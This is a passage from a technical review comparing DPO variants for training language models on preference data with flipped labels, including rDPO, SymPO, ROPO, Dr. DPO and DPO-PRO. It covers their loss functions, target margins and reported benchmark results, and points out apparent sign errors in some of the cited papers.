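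A simulation by Luo and colleagues removes these doubts because the true preferences are known. Each comparison has 10 or 50 numerical features, and a hidden set of weights on them determines the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Each dataset has 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. Combining these options with three levels of preference strength gives 12 settings, and each was simulated 100 times. The error is the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true vector.

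| Method | Error with no flips | Error with 10% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 |

When no labels were flipped, every correction made the estimate worse, and rDPO nearly tripled the error. rDPO's error was lower with 10% of labels flipped than with none. Assuming flips that did not exist produced a larger error (0.445) than ignoring a 10% noise rate (0.364), which is consistent with the asymmetry in the formula for s. The mixture likelihood has the same target as rDPO, but the wrong rate increased its error less, which fits its fading gradient.

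For each method, the simulation used the rate from a small grid that gave the lowest log-loss on clean validation labels. The grid presumably started above 0, since including 0 would have let rDPO match DPO when there were no flips. Practitioners would avoid much of the damage if they included 0, meaning no correction, among the candidates and had clean labels to tell when it was best.

The error measure counts both the length and the direction of the estimated weights, and a wrong rate distorts the length. Averaged over random flips at 10% to 40%, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for both DPO and rDPO. Neither the wrong rate nor the correction would have made a difference to someone who needs only a ranking of answers. But the length matters in preference training, because it determines how far the language model moves.

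### Training runs and trusted labels

A grid search over noise rates multiplies the number of training runs. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, which used machines with 16 A100 GPUs, trying four candidate rates for each of three datasets and three noise levels takes 36 runs of rDPO, or 72 if they repeated the search for both models. cDPO needs the same number again, while plain DPO needs no such search.

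Smaller models make the search practical. Luo and colleagues report that two passes over 19,852 pairs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters took 5.4 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or 3.2 hours on an RTX 4090. Their own method adds little to DPO's training time, so an rDPO run should take about as long. Four rates with three random seeds each would take about 65 hours on the RTX 3090 and 38 on the RTX 4090. Judging 2,000 answers from each of the 12 models adds 24,000 comparisons.

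The search also needs trusted labels to find the true rate. The validation sets in the simulation used the clean labels of 20% of the comparisons, so each dataset needed 400 or 1,600 trusted labels, about as many as a direct estimate needs. A practitioner with 500 expert labels and a reward model trained on other data can compute an assumed rate from them without training the language model, then use two training runs to compare training at that rate with training without correction.

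## Losses whose best answer does not depend on the rate

Flipped labels move the minimum of the DPO loss, so corrections such as rDPO need an assumed noise rate to undo the shift. Symmetric losses keep the same minimum at every uniform noise rate below one half, which means they can be used without estimating the rate.

### Why the rate drops out

A loss is symmetric if its values at m and −m always add up to the same constant:

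l(m) + l(−m) = K

Take a pair whose margin would be m under the error-free label. A correct record gives a loss of l(m), and a flipped one gives l(−m), which equals K − l(m). With uniform noise, the average is

(1 − epsilon) l(m) + epsilon (K − l(m)) = (1 − 2 epsilon) l(m) + epsilon K

A model's noisy loss, averaged over the dataset, is therefore its clean loss times 1 − 2 epsilon, plus a constant, so a model with a lower clean loss than another also has a lower noisy loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove this for reward models, and their lemma on shuffled answers extends it to one-sided errors. The result also holds for models too inflexible to fit q.

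The unbiased correction behind rDPO leads to the same conclusion. For a symmetric loss it gives (l(m) − epsilon' K) / (1 − 2 epsilon'), so the assumed rate only rescales the loss and shifts it by a constant.

The DPO loss is not symmetric. Its values at m and −m add up to 1.39 when m is 0, 2.25 when m is 2 and 4.04 when m is 4. The sigmoid loss, sigmoid(−m), is the model's implied probability that the marked loser is better, and its two values always add up to 1. Nishimori and colleagues put symmetric losses in place of the DPO loss and leave the margin as it is. They call the method Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They compare these losses:

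| Loss | Formula | Convex | Symmetric | Recovers exact rewards from clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | Yes | No | No |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(m)) | No | Yes | No |
| Ramp | (1 − m) / 2, limited to between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | Yes | Yes | No |

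A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line. If l(m) is convex, so is l(−m), but symmetry makes l(−m) equal to K − l(m), which is concave, and only a straight line is both. The unhinged loss is one example, and it falls without limit as the margin grows.

Symmetry does not reduce the amount of data needed. Flipped labels still shrink the difference between two models' average losses, so a noise rate of 0.4 requires roughly 25 times as many pairs as clean labels would, as it does for rDPO.

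### All-or-nothing preferences

The price of symmetry is the strength of each preference. Let s again be the model's implied chance that the first answer of a pair is better. The average sigmoid loss over many recorded labels is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q + (1 − 2q)s

This is a straight line in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 if q is above one half and at s = 0 if q is below. Liang and colleagues prove this all-or-nothing result and present it as an advantage because the optimum is the same with and without flips.

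The table compares target margins at a noise rate of 0.2.

| Clean preference p | Observed preference q | Correct margin | DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | infinite |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | infinite |

With noisy labels, DPO shrinks the margins of both near-ties and near-consensus pairs, but the two margins still differ. The sigmoid loss gives both kinds of pair the same target. This discards more information than an unknown noise rate requires, because noisy labels still determine the relative strengths of preferences.

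As the assumed noise rate approaches one half, the mixture likelihood loss becomes the sigmoid loss, apart from its scale and a constant, and rDPO becomes the unhinged loss. Symmetric losses therefore correspond to the most pessimistic assumption possible, that almost half of all labels are flipped. Under that assumption, even a 53–47 split among recorded labels would imply a unanimous clean preference.

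Stopping training early preserves some of the difference in strength between preferences. The average push on a margin is proportional to 2q − 1, so it is nine times as strong for the pair with p = 0.95 as for the pair with p = 0.55. In the simplified calculation used earlier for rDPO, the margins after 20 units of time are 0.30 for the weaker preference and 1.95 for the stronger, which give preferences of 0.57 and 0.88. After 2,000 units the margins are 4.7 and 7.0, and both preferences exceed 0.99. The length of training therefore plays part of the role of the assumed rate.

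With an infinite target margin, beta also no longer determines how far the odds must move, only how soon the gradient shrinks as they change.

The sigmoid loss is also slow to correct badly ranked pairs. Its gradient weight at margin m is sigmoid(m) × sigmoid(−m), which is the same at m and −m, so a flipped label has no more influence than a correct one on the same pair. But the weight falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.02 at −4, where DPO's weight is 0.98. In the simplified calculation, correct labels take 63 units of time to bring a margin from −4 to 0, against 5 units for DPO. Every margin starts at 0, so this matters only when updates from other pairs have made a pair's margin strongly negative.

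### Whether the right order is enough

Nishimori and colleagues argue that a model can improve without learning how strongly one answer is preferred to another. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if it puts any two answers with different true rewards in the right order. In preference optimisation, the learned reward is beta times the log-probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model. If this reward is rank-preserving, the trained model has a higher expected true reward than the reference model.

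The proof is short. For each answer, let w be its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The average of w over the reference model's answers is 1, so

expected reward after training − expected reward before = covariance of w and the true reward

where the covariance is also over the reference model's answers. If w rises with the reward, the covariance is positive.

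The theorem does not give the size of the improvement. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Ratios of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 preserve the order of the rewards, and so do ratios of 1.02, 1 and 0.98. The first set raises the expected reward from 1 to 1.33, while the second raises it to only 1.013.

To connect the theorem with preference labels, Nishimori and colleagues assume that:

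- the majority prefers the answer with the higher reward
- every possible pair of answers has a positive chance of appearing in the data
- at least two answers differ in reward, and the reference model can produce every answer.

They also assume unlimited data and a flip probability that doesn't depend on the content of the pair. They acknowledge both limits, and note that annotators probably make more mistakes when the answers are similar. Im and Li do study how generalisation declines with the noise rate and the number of samples, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO.

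Real datasets are furthest from meeting the coverage assumption, since they contain only a few of the possible answers to each prompt. In the example, suppose the data compare only the answers with rewards of 2 and 1. Training could lower the better answer's probability from 0.33 to 0.30, lower the other's to almost 0, and move the remaining 0.70 to the uncompared answer. The model would then rank the compared pair correctly, but its expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.6. DPO can fail in the same way, although its finite target limits how far the odds on a disputed pair have to move.

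When each prompt has two answers, the guarantee applies to DPO as well as to symmetric losses. It covers every classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose best margin has the same sign as the majority preference, and the DPO loss is one of these. Uniform flips leave the majority preference unchanged, so plain DPO also ranks the two answers correctly with unlimited data and a flexible model, and it keeps some information about how strong the preference is.

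The symmetric sigmoid loss has a theoretical advantage over DPO when the model cannot fit every q. Suppose answers A, B, D and C to one prompt have rewards of 4.5, 4, 2 and 0, and almost all comparisons are A with C, B with D, and D with C. At a noise rate of 0.2, the observed log-odds for these pairs are 1.35, 0.99 and 0.99, respectively. DPO places A about 1.35 above C but B about 1.97 above C, so it ranks B over A. With clean labels, it would have ranked A over B. The sigmoid loss approaches its minimum only when all four answers are in the right order, if the data also include a few comparisons of the other pairs.

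With limited data, all-or-nothing targets make mistakes on near-ties larger. If 100 recorded labels share a margin and q is 0.53, there is about a 24% chance that most of them favour the worse answer. In that case, DPO would usually learn a small margin in the wrong direction, while the sigmoid loss would push the margin towards minus infinity. The model would lose little reward because such answers are nearly equally good, but it would move far from the reference model for no benefit.

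### SymPO's experiments

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. An image's true reward was its digit, and they drew each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then flipped up to 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and trained a small network for 100 passes. Accuracy is the share of 1,000 test pairs on which the network gave the larger digit the higher reward, averaged over five runs.

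Even without flips, some labels favour the smaller digit, because the Bradley-Terry model draws labels at random. The second column of the table shows how many training labels should favour the larger digit, assuming all ten digits are equally common.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring the larger digit | Logistic | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
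| 10% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.6% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

With the logistic loss, the network's accuracy stays close to the share of training labels that favour the larger digit. A network that copied the recorded label of a similar training pair would score about the same, so this network probably memorised flipped labels over its 100 training passes. Early stopping might have prevented much of this, but the comparison does not include it.

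The tolerance proof applies equally to the unhinged loss, so it does not explain the lead of the ramp and sigmoid losses. The unhinged loss had the lowest accuracy on unflipped labels and was far behind the other two at every noise rate. The ramp and sigmoid losses differ from it in having a gradient that fades or vanishes on pairs the model ranks strongly against the label. Once the network has learned to recognise digits, most pairs with flipped labels fall into that group and have little further influence. Even so, accuracy fell by more than 20 points between no flips and 40% flips. The proof concerns the best model with unlimited data, and 10,000 pairs are not enough to determine that model.

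For language models, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with beta at 0.1 for every method. They gave rDPO the rate of added flips as its assumed rate. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were more helpful than reference answers. These are the win rates in per cent:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, original labels | HH-RLHF, 20% flipped | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, original labels | UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
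|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss scored above DPO in every column. It led by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 on UltraFeedback with the original labels, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped. Its lead with the original labels could be due to errors in those labels, or to a difference in how far each loss moves the model at the same beta and learning rate, since the researchers tuned neither setting separately for each loss.

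The figures are averages over ten random seeds for generating answers, so their spread does not include variation between training runs. The rDPO row may also be unreliable, because the formula that Nishimori and colleagues print for rDPO adds the loss for the reversed label where it should subtract it, which turns the correction into a rescaled form of label smoothing. The scores are not enough to tell whether the code has the same error. Such an error would not affect the comparison with plain DPO.

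The journal version of *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SymPO's performance at high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods. That is a fair summary, since the ramp loss performed as well as DPO on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped.

### ROPO's mixed loss

Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), the method of Liang and colleagues, combines a partly symmetric loss with a filter that drops suspicious pairs. The loss is a weighted sum of the DPO loss L(m) and the sigmoid loss:

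4 alpha / (1 + alpha)² × [L(m) + alpha × sigmoid(−m)]

Alpha, which is at least 1, controls how much the sigmoid part dominates, and the factor in front keeps the largest gradient weight at 1. Liang and colleagues set alpha to 14 in their main experiments. They keep some of the DPO loss because it leads the model to learn softer preferences, which they think could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

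| Margin m | Gradient weight, DPO | Gradient weight, sigmoid | Gradient weight, ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The ROPO weight stays above 0.25 no matter how strongly the model's ranking of a pair contradicts the label, so a correct label can still fix a wrong ranking, but a flipped label has just as much influence.

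The mixed loss has finite targets, but they depend on the noise rate. Balancing the upward and downward pushes gives

s − q = alpha × (2q − 1) × s(1 − s)

For alpha = 14, the solutions are as follows.

| Clean preference p | Correct margin | ROPO target, no flips | ROPO target, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 2.56 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 5.60 | 3.56 |

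The mixed loss exaggerates every preference, especially weak ones, but keeps their order of strength. Label flips still shrink the targets, by 36% for p = 0.95 compared with 59% for plain DPO, so the loss only partly removes the effect of the unknown rate.

### The filter and the replacement pairs

Liang and colleagues formulate training as a problem with two sets of unknowns: the parameters of the model, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. The weights must add up to a share 1 − rho of the number of pairs. For a given model, the best choice is to give weight 1 to the pairs with the lowest loss and weight 0 to the rest. ROPO therefore alternates between two steps:

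1. Train the model on the pairs that have weight 1.
2. Compute the loss of each pair, and drop the share rho with the highest loss.

The filter is meant to work because a model that has learned the common patterns will rank flipped pairs against their labels. Liang and colleagues add that the sigmoid loss separates flipped from correct labels more easily than the DPO loss. In their example, with a noise rate of 0.3 and p = 0.6, the model's preference probabilities must lie within 4 percentage points of their optimum under the DPO loss, but only within 50 points under the sigmoid loss.

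This comparison makes the difference look larger than it is. In the example, the DPO optimum is 0.54 and the sigmoid optimum is 1, but both conditions require only that the model's probability for the better answer exceed 0.5. All three losses also fall steadily as the margin rises, so for a given model they rank the pairs in the same order and drop the same ones. Any advantage must come from the model that the loss has trained.

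That advantage was visible when Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on forum-post summaries. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, 60% were flipped under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. They had probably flipped 20% of all labels, because 34% would be worse than chance at a rate of 40%. For every 100 pairs, the ROPO filter would then remove 12 of the 20 flipped labels and 8 unflipped ones, leaving 8 flips among 80 pairs, or 10%. Filtering with the DPO model would leave 16.5%.

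The filter cannot distinguish flipped labels from sincere minority preferences. In the earlier example of 100 annotators with p = 0.9, the 26 labels against the majority include 8 sincere ones. If the filter drops 20 labels from this pair, it removes on average about 14 flipped labels and 6 sincere ones, and the observed preference rises from 0.74 to 0.925, slightly above the clean value of 0.9. With no flips, the same filter would remove all 10 labels against the majority and 10 labels that agree with it.

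Dropping pairs can also remove useful prompts, so ROPO samples three new answers from the current model for each dropped prompt. It pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, labels the original as the winner in all six pairs, and adds only the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. Liang and colleagues emphasise that this needs no external model. However, the new labels assume that the original answers are better than the model's own, which becomes less likely to hold as the model improves. The added pairs also give ROPO training data that the other methods in the comparison lack.

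### ROPO's results

The table gives win rates in per cent from the same comparison that tested rDPO and cDPO, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model and dataset | ROPO, original | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% | DPO, original | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 75.40 | 76.27 | 74.04 | 69.81 | 68.32 | 65.84 |
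| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 79.00 | 77.80 | 75.80 | 63.00 | 56.80 | 49.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 68.94 | 69.44 | 66.71 | 60.50 | 56.15 | 54.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 55.90 | 54.41 | 54.53 | 51.06 | 46.09 | 44.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 78.80 | 78.00 | 79.20 | 56.80 | 42.40 | 35.20 |

ROPO lost at most 3.4 points when 40% of the labels were reversed, while DPO lost between 4.0 and 21.6. ROPO's average lead over DPO grew from 9.6 points with the original labels to 17.7 with 40% reversed. Liang and colleagues take the lead on the original labels as a sign that those labels already contain a lot of noise, but the replacement pairs could also explain part of that lead.

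ROPO's largest leads are on TL;DR, where their size depends on the number of training passes. With 20% of labels reversed, the table compares DPO after one pass with ROPO after three, and ROPO leads by 21.0 points with Mistral-7B and 35.6 with Llama-2-7B. After one pass each, the leads were 12.0 and 16.0 points. Further passes made DPO worse and ROPO better, which fits the idea that ROPO resists memorising reversed labels.

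An ablation adds the parts of ROPO one at a time, for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO loss | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| ROPO loss, filter and replacement pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

In these figures the loss contributes more than the filter, which Liang and colleagues call the most effective part. With 40% of labels reversed, the loss adds 3.7 points and the filter adds 1.7, while the replacement pairs lower the score by 0.4. On the original labels, the loss alone scores 1.4 points below DPO, but that DPO figure comes from another team's model. Of these differences, only the 3.7-point gain from the loss is clearly larger than sampling error.

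Liang and colleagues also tested four practical noise settings in the ICML 2025 version. They report that ROPO outperformed all baselines in those settings and under random flips, and that its lead grew with the noise rate.

### How the rate returns in the filter

ROPO doesn't require an assumed noise rate, but the user must choose rho, the share of pairs to drop, and that choice still depends on the unknown rate. Liang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30% and recommend 20%. They found that 20% or 30% could work better than 10%, which they attribute to preference data generally containing 20% to 30% noise. For this range they cite Gao and colleagues, whose figures mostly measure disagreement between judges, not flipped labels.

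A wrong rho seems to do less harm than a wrong assumed rate in rDPO. Liang and colleagues chose alpha and rho without added flips and kept the same values after reversing 20% or 40% of the labels, but they searched for rDPO's rate again at each noise level. With 40% reversed, a filter that drops 20% of pairs can remove at most half of the flips, yet ROPO's win rates hardly fell. The loss limits the damage from the flips that remain. Setting rho too high discards correct labels, most likely those for hard pairs and minority preferences.

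The user also has to choose alpha. Liang and colleagues tried 6, 14 and 30, which keep the gradient weight of badly ranked pairs above about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The smaller values worked better for dialogue and the larger ones for summaries. The researchers suggest that summarising is the more objective task and therefore more sensitive to noise.

Liang and colleagues name the fixed ratio as a limitation because it can remove too many or too few pairs when the noise rate is unknown, and they propose a ratio that adapts to the data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a function that weights each pair individually. Hölder-DPO, covered in a later section, estimates the share of flipped labels.

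## Allowing for a bounded amount of error instead of a rate

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the unknown noise rate with a limit on how far the recorded data may be from the truth. One chooses a radius R, considers every distribution of preference data within that distance of the dataset, and trains the model to minimise

the largest average loss over all distributions within distance R of the data

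R only has to be at least as large as the true error. A common measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Under uniform noise at rate epsilon, the clean labels lie within a divergence of −log(1 − epsilon) of the recorded ones. Someone who knew only that the rate was at most 20% could therefore set R to about 0.22.

The radius extends in every direction, so for the earlier pair with p = 0.9 and q = 0.74, the smallest radius that includes 0.9 also includes 0.55. If the model favours the first answer, 0.55 gives a higher loss than 0.9. Training against the worst case therefore lowers the target margin to about 0.22, which is further from the correct margin of 2.20 than the 1.05 that plain DPO would learn. This makes the model more cautious, although undoing the flips requires it to be more confident.

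*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard worst-case method to DPO. Its KL version, KLDPO, weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss / tau), where the temperature tau replaces the radius. The paper uses values of tau between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight.

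KLDPO was designed for a different problem, in which the people who use a model have different preferences from the people who labelled its data. In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on labels that mostly favoured texts expressing fear, then tested as the preference moved towards anger. KLDPO was more robust to this shift than DPO. Giving high-loss pairs extra weight makes sense if they represent an under-sampled group, but it is harmful if their labels are flipped.

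### Dr. DPO and the direction of its weights

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed Dr. DPO for flipped labels. Its loss is

−beta' × log(average of exp(−L(m) / beta'))

where L(m) is the DPO loss of a pair and beta' is a new setting, unrelated to DPO's beta. Each pair's DPO gradient is multiplied by exp(−L(m) / beta'), divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. A high loss therefore reduces a pair's weight.

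Suppose a batch has four pairs and the last label is flipped. The table compares Dr. DPO at beta' = 1 with the worst-case weights at tau = 1. Plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 1.

| Pair | Margin m | DPO loss | Dr. DPO weight | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Flipped | −2 | 2.13 | 0.20 | 2.68 |

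When each pair's weight is multiplied by its DPO gradient weight, the flipped pair accounts for 53% of the total gradient on the margins in plain DPO, 16% in Dr. DPO and 87% under worst-case weighting. Dr. DPO would also reduce the influence of a correctly labelled pair that the model misranks.

Wu and colleagues derive their weights from the distribution within the radius that maximises the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. This is the most favourable distribution, although they describe their method as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* also points out that the loss is a soft minimum and not the worst-case risk. The same choice of sign affects the theorem that Wu and colleagues offer as a guarantee. Its proof gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood under the ideal distribution, but a robustness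 guarantee needs an upper bound on the loss.

Down-weighting high-loss pairs is still a reasonable response to flips. It just needs a different justification, which the next calculation supplies.

### What beta' assumes about the noise

At the default beta' = 1, exp(−L(m)) equals sigmoid(m), so the Dr. DPO loss is −log(1 − average sigmoid loss). Minimising it over the whole dataset is the same as minimising the symmetric sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO at its default therefore has the same tolerance of uniform noise and the same all-or-nothing targets as that loss.

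Larger values of beta' give finite targets. With unlimited data and a flexible model, setting the slope to zero gives

target margin = beta' / (beta' − 1) × log(q / (1 − q))

which is the plain DPO target times a constant. For weak preferences, this constant cancels the shrinkage from flips when beta' = 1 / (2 epsilon). The table shows two pairs at a true noise rate of 0.2.

| beta' | Noise rate it would correct | Target for p = 0.6 (correct: 0.41) | Target for p = 0.9 (correct: 2.20) |
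|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (plain DPO) | 0 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 2.09 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 5.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

Choosing beta' therefore still requires a guess at the unknown noise rate. A wrong guess does less damage than in rDPO, since the target stays finite for every beta' above 1. Assuming a rate of 0.25 gives the stronger pair a margin of 2.09, compared with 3.89 in rDPO. But the constant is the same for every pair, so these settings, like a smaller beta in plain DPO, cannot restore both strong and weak preferences. Any further advantage must arise when data is limited, where the low weight on badly ranked pairs makes flipped labels harder to memorise.

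The method becomes risky when beta' is below 1. At beta' = 0.5, once the margin of a pair with q = 0.74 has fallen below −1.05, it keeps falling, although most of the pair's labels favour the answer the model is moving away from.

Batch size acts as a hidden setting because the published code averages over each batch. With one pair per batch, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves plain DPO. Training with very small batches therefore gives little of the intended effect, even if gradients are accumulated.

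### Dr. DPO's results

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for one pass on HH-RLHF. Accuracy means agreement with the recorded test labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the answer marked as better in the dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 40% flipped |
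|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO leads in every column. With 40% of the labels flipped, its divergence from the reference model was 7.96, against 8.32 for DPO, so its lead did not come from moving further from that model. The accuracy figures are more believable than the win rates, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, which better use of the labels cannot explain. The win rate also rose, from 53.62 to 56.71, in a second evaluation at a temperature of 0.7.

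The researchers recommend beta' = 1 without extensive tuning. They found that the best value falls as noise rises, as the formula predicts, and say that other applications may need a search. Searching with noisy validation labels has the same weakness as tuning rDPO's rate on them. Keeping the default is easier than guessing a rate, but it loses the strength of preferences.

### DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, returns to the true worst case but narrows what may vary. Prompts and answers are observed directly, so it treats them as reliable and allows for error only in the preference probability. This prevents the worst case from concentrating on unlikely prompts. For each pair, the probability may take any value p' with

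(p' − q)² ≤ R × q(1 − q)

The loss is linear in p', so the worst value lies at one end of this range. If the model ranks the first answer higher, the worst value is q − √(R q(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. If the model ranks the second answer higher, it is q + √(R q(1 − q)), or 1 if that exceeds 1. Training uses this value in place of q, which adds almost no computation.

The result equals the DPO loss plus a penalty:

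√(R q(1 − q)) × |m|

with a smaller coefficient where the limit of 0 or 1 applies. The penalty discourages large margins in either direction, most of all when q is near one half. With R = 0.1 and q = 0.74, the worst value is 0.60 and the target margin falls from 1.05 to 0.41. Any pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65 gets a target of exactly zero. At a noise rate of 0.2, that includes every clean preference between 0.25 and 0.75.

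DPO-PRO needs a soft score for q, such as a share of votes or a probability from a reward model. A single recorded label gives q = 0 or q = 1, which makes the penalty zero and reduces the method to plain DPO. For such data, the DPO-PRO paper suggests replacing 1 with 1 − epsilon' and 0 with epsilon', which again requires the practitioner to assume a noise rate. With epsilon' = 0.1 and R = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats a pair that the model ranks the same way as its label as cDPO would with a rate of 0.195.

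### DPO-PRO's experiments

One test used a real planning problem from a maternal health programme in India, where health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week. Llama 3 (8B) had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into reward functions for allocating the calls. The soft scores came from an AI judge, which compared 50 pairs of reward functions for each of 190 instructions, ten times per pair.

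The researchers then shifted each score the way uniform label flips at rate epsilon would. Their "low noise" setting, epsilon = 0.3, is still fairly noisy because it leaves only 40% of each preference's distance from an even split. The table gives win rates in per cent against the reward functions in the training data.

| Noise added | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
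| epsilon = 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO scored almost 20 points below plain DPO without added noise and almost 19 points above it with noise. Its score rose by 28.6 points when noise was added. Noise cannot add information, so the rise must reflect chance or something else, such as how far training moved the model. At R = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.3, even a pair on which the judge was unanimous has a target margin of only 0.22, and a pair on which it split 8 to 2 has a target margin of zero.

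The Dr. DPO column also needs care because the formula that *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* prints for this baseline has the opposite sign, which gives high-loss pairs more weight. If the code matches the formula, the column shows results for a worst-case method like KLDPO.

The standard benchmark used the UltraFeedback dataset and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. One reward model both supplied the training preferences and compared the trained model's answers with those marked as preferred in the dataset. GPT-4o-mini was a second judge. The results are win rates in per cent.

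| Method | Reward model, no noise | Reward model, epsilon 0.3 | Reward model, epsilon 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | GPT-4o-mini, epsilon 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, epsilon 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, R = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, R = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
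| DPO-PRO, R = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

In the table of reward-model measures, all three versions of DPO-PRO score below both baselines at epsilon = 0.3 with either judge, although the researchers write that the method beats the baselines at every noise level.

DPO-PRO leads consistently only at epsilon = 0.6, where the majority preference is reversed and a model does best by learning nothing from the labels. Every q then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so at R = 0.1 every target margin is zero and the model should stay close to its starting point. This lead shows that ignoring misleading labels helps, but it doesn't show that DPO-PRO can recover the preferences behind them.

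The radius that scored best under the reward model was 0.008 without noise and 0.1 at the highest noise level. The health experiment fixed the radius at 0.1, and the researchers give no rule for choosing it. Choosing a radius is no easier than guessing a noise rate, and a practitioner with only one label per pair has to guess the rate as well.

### Trimming the pairs that a flip could affect most

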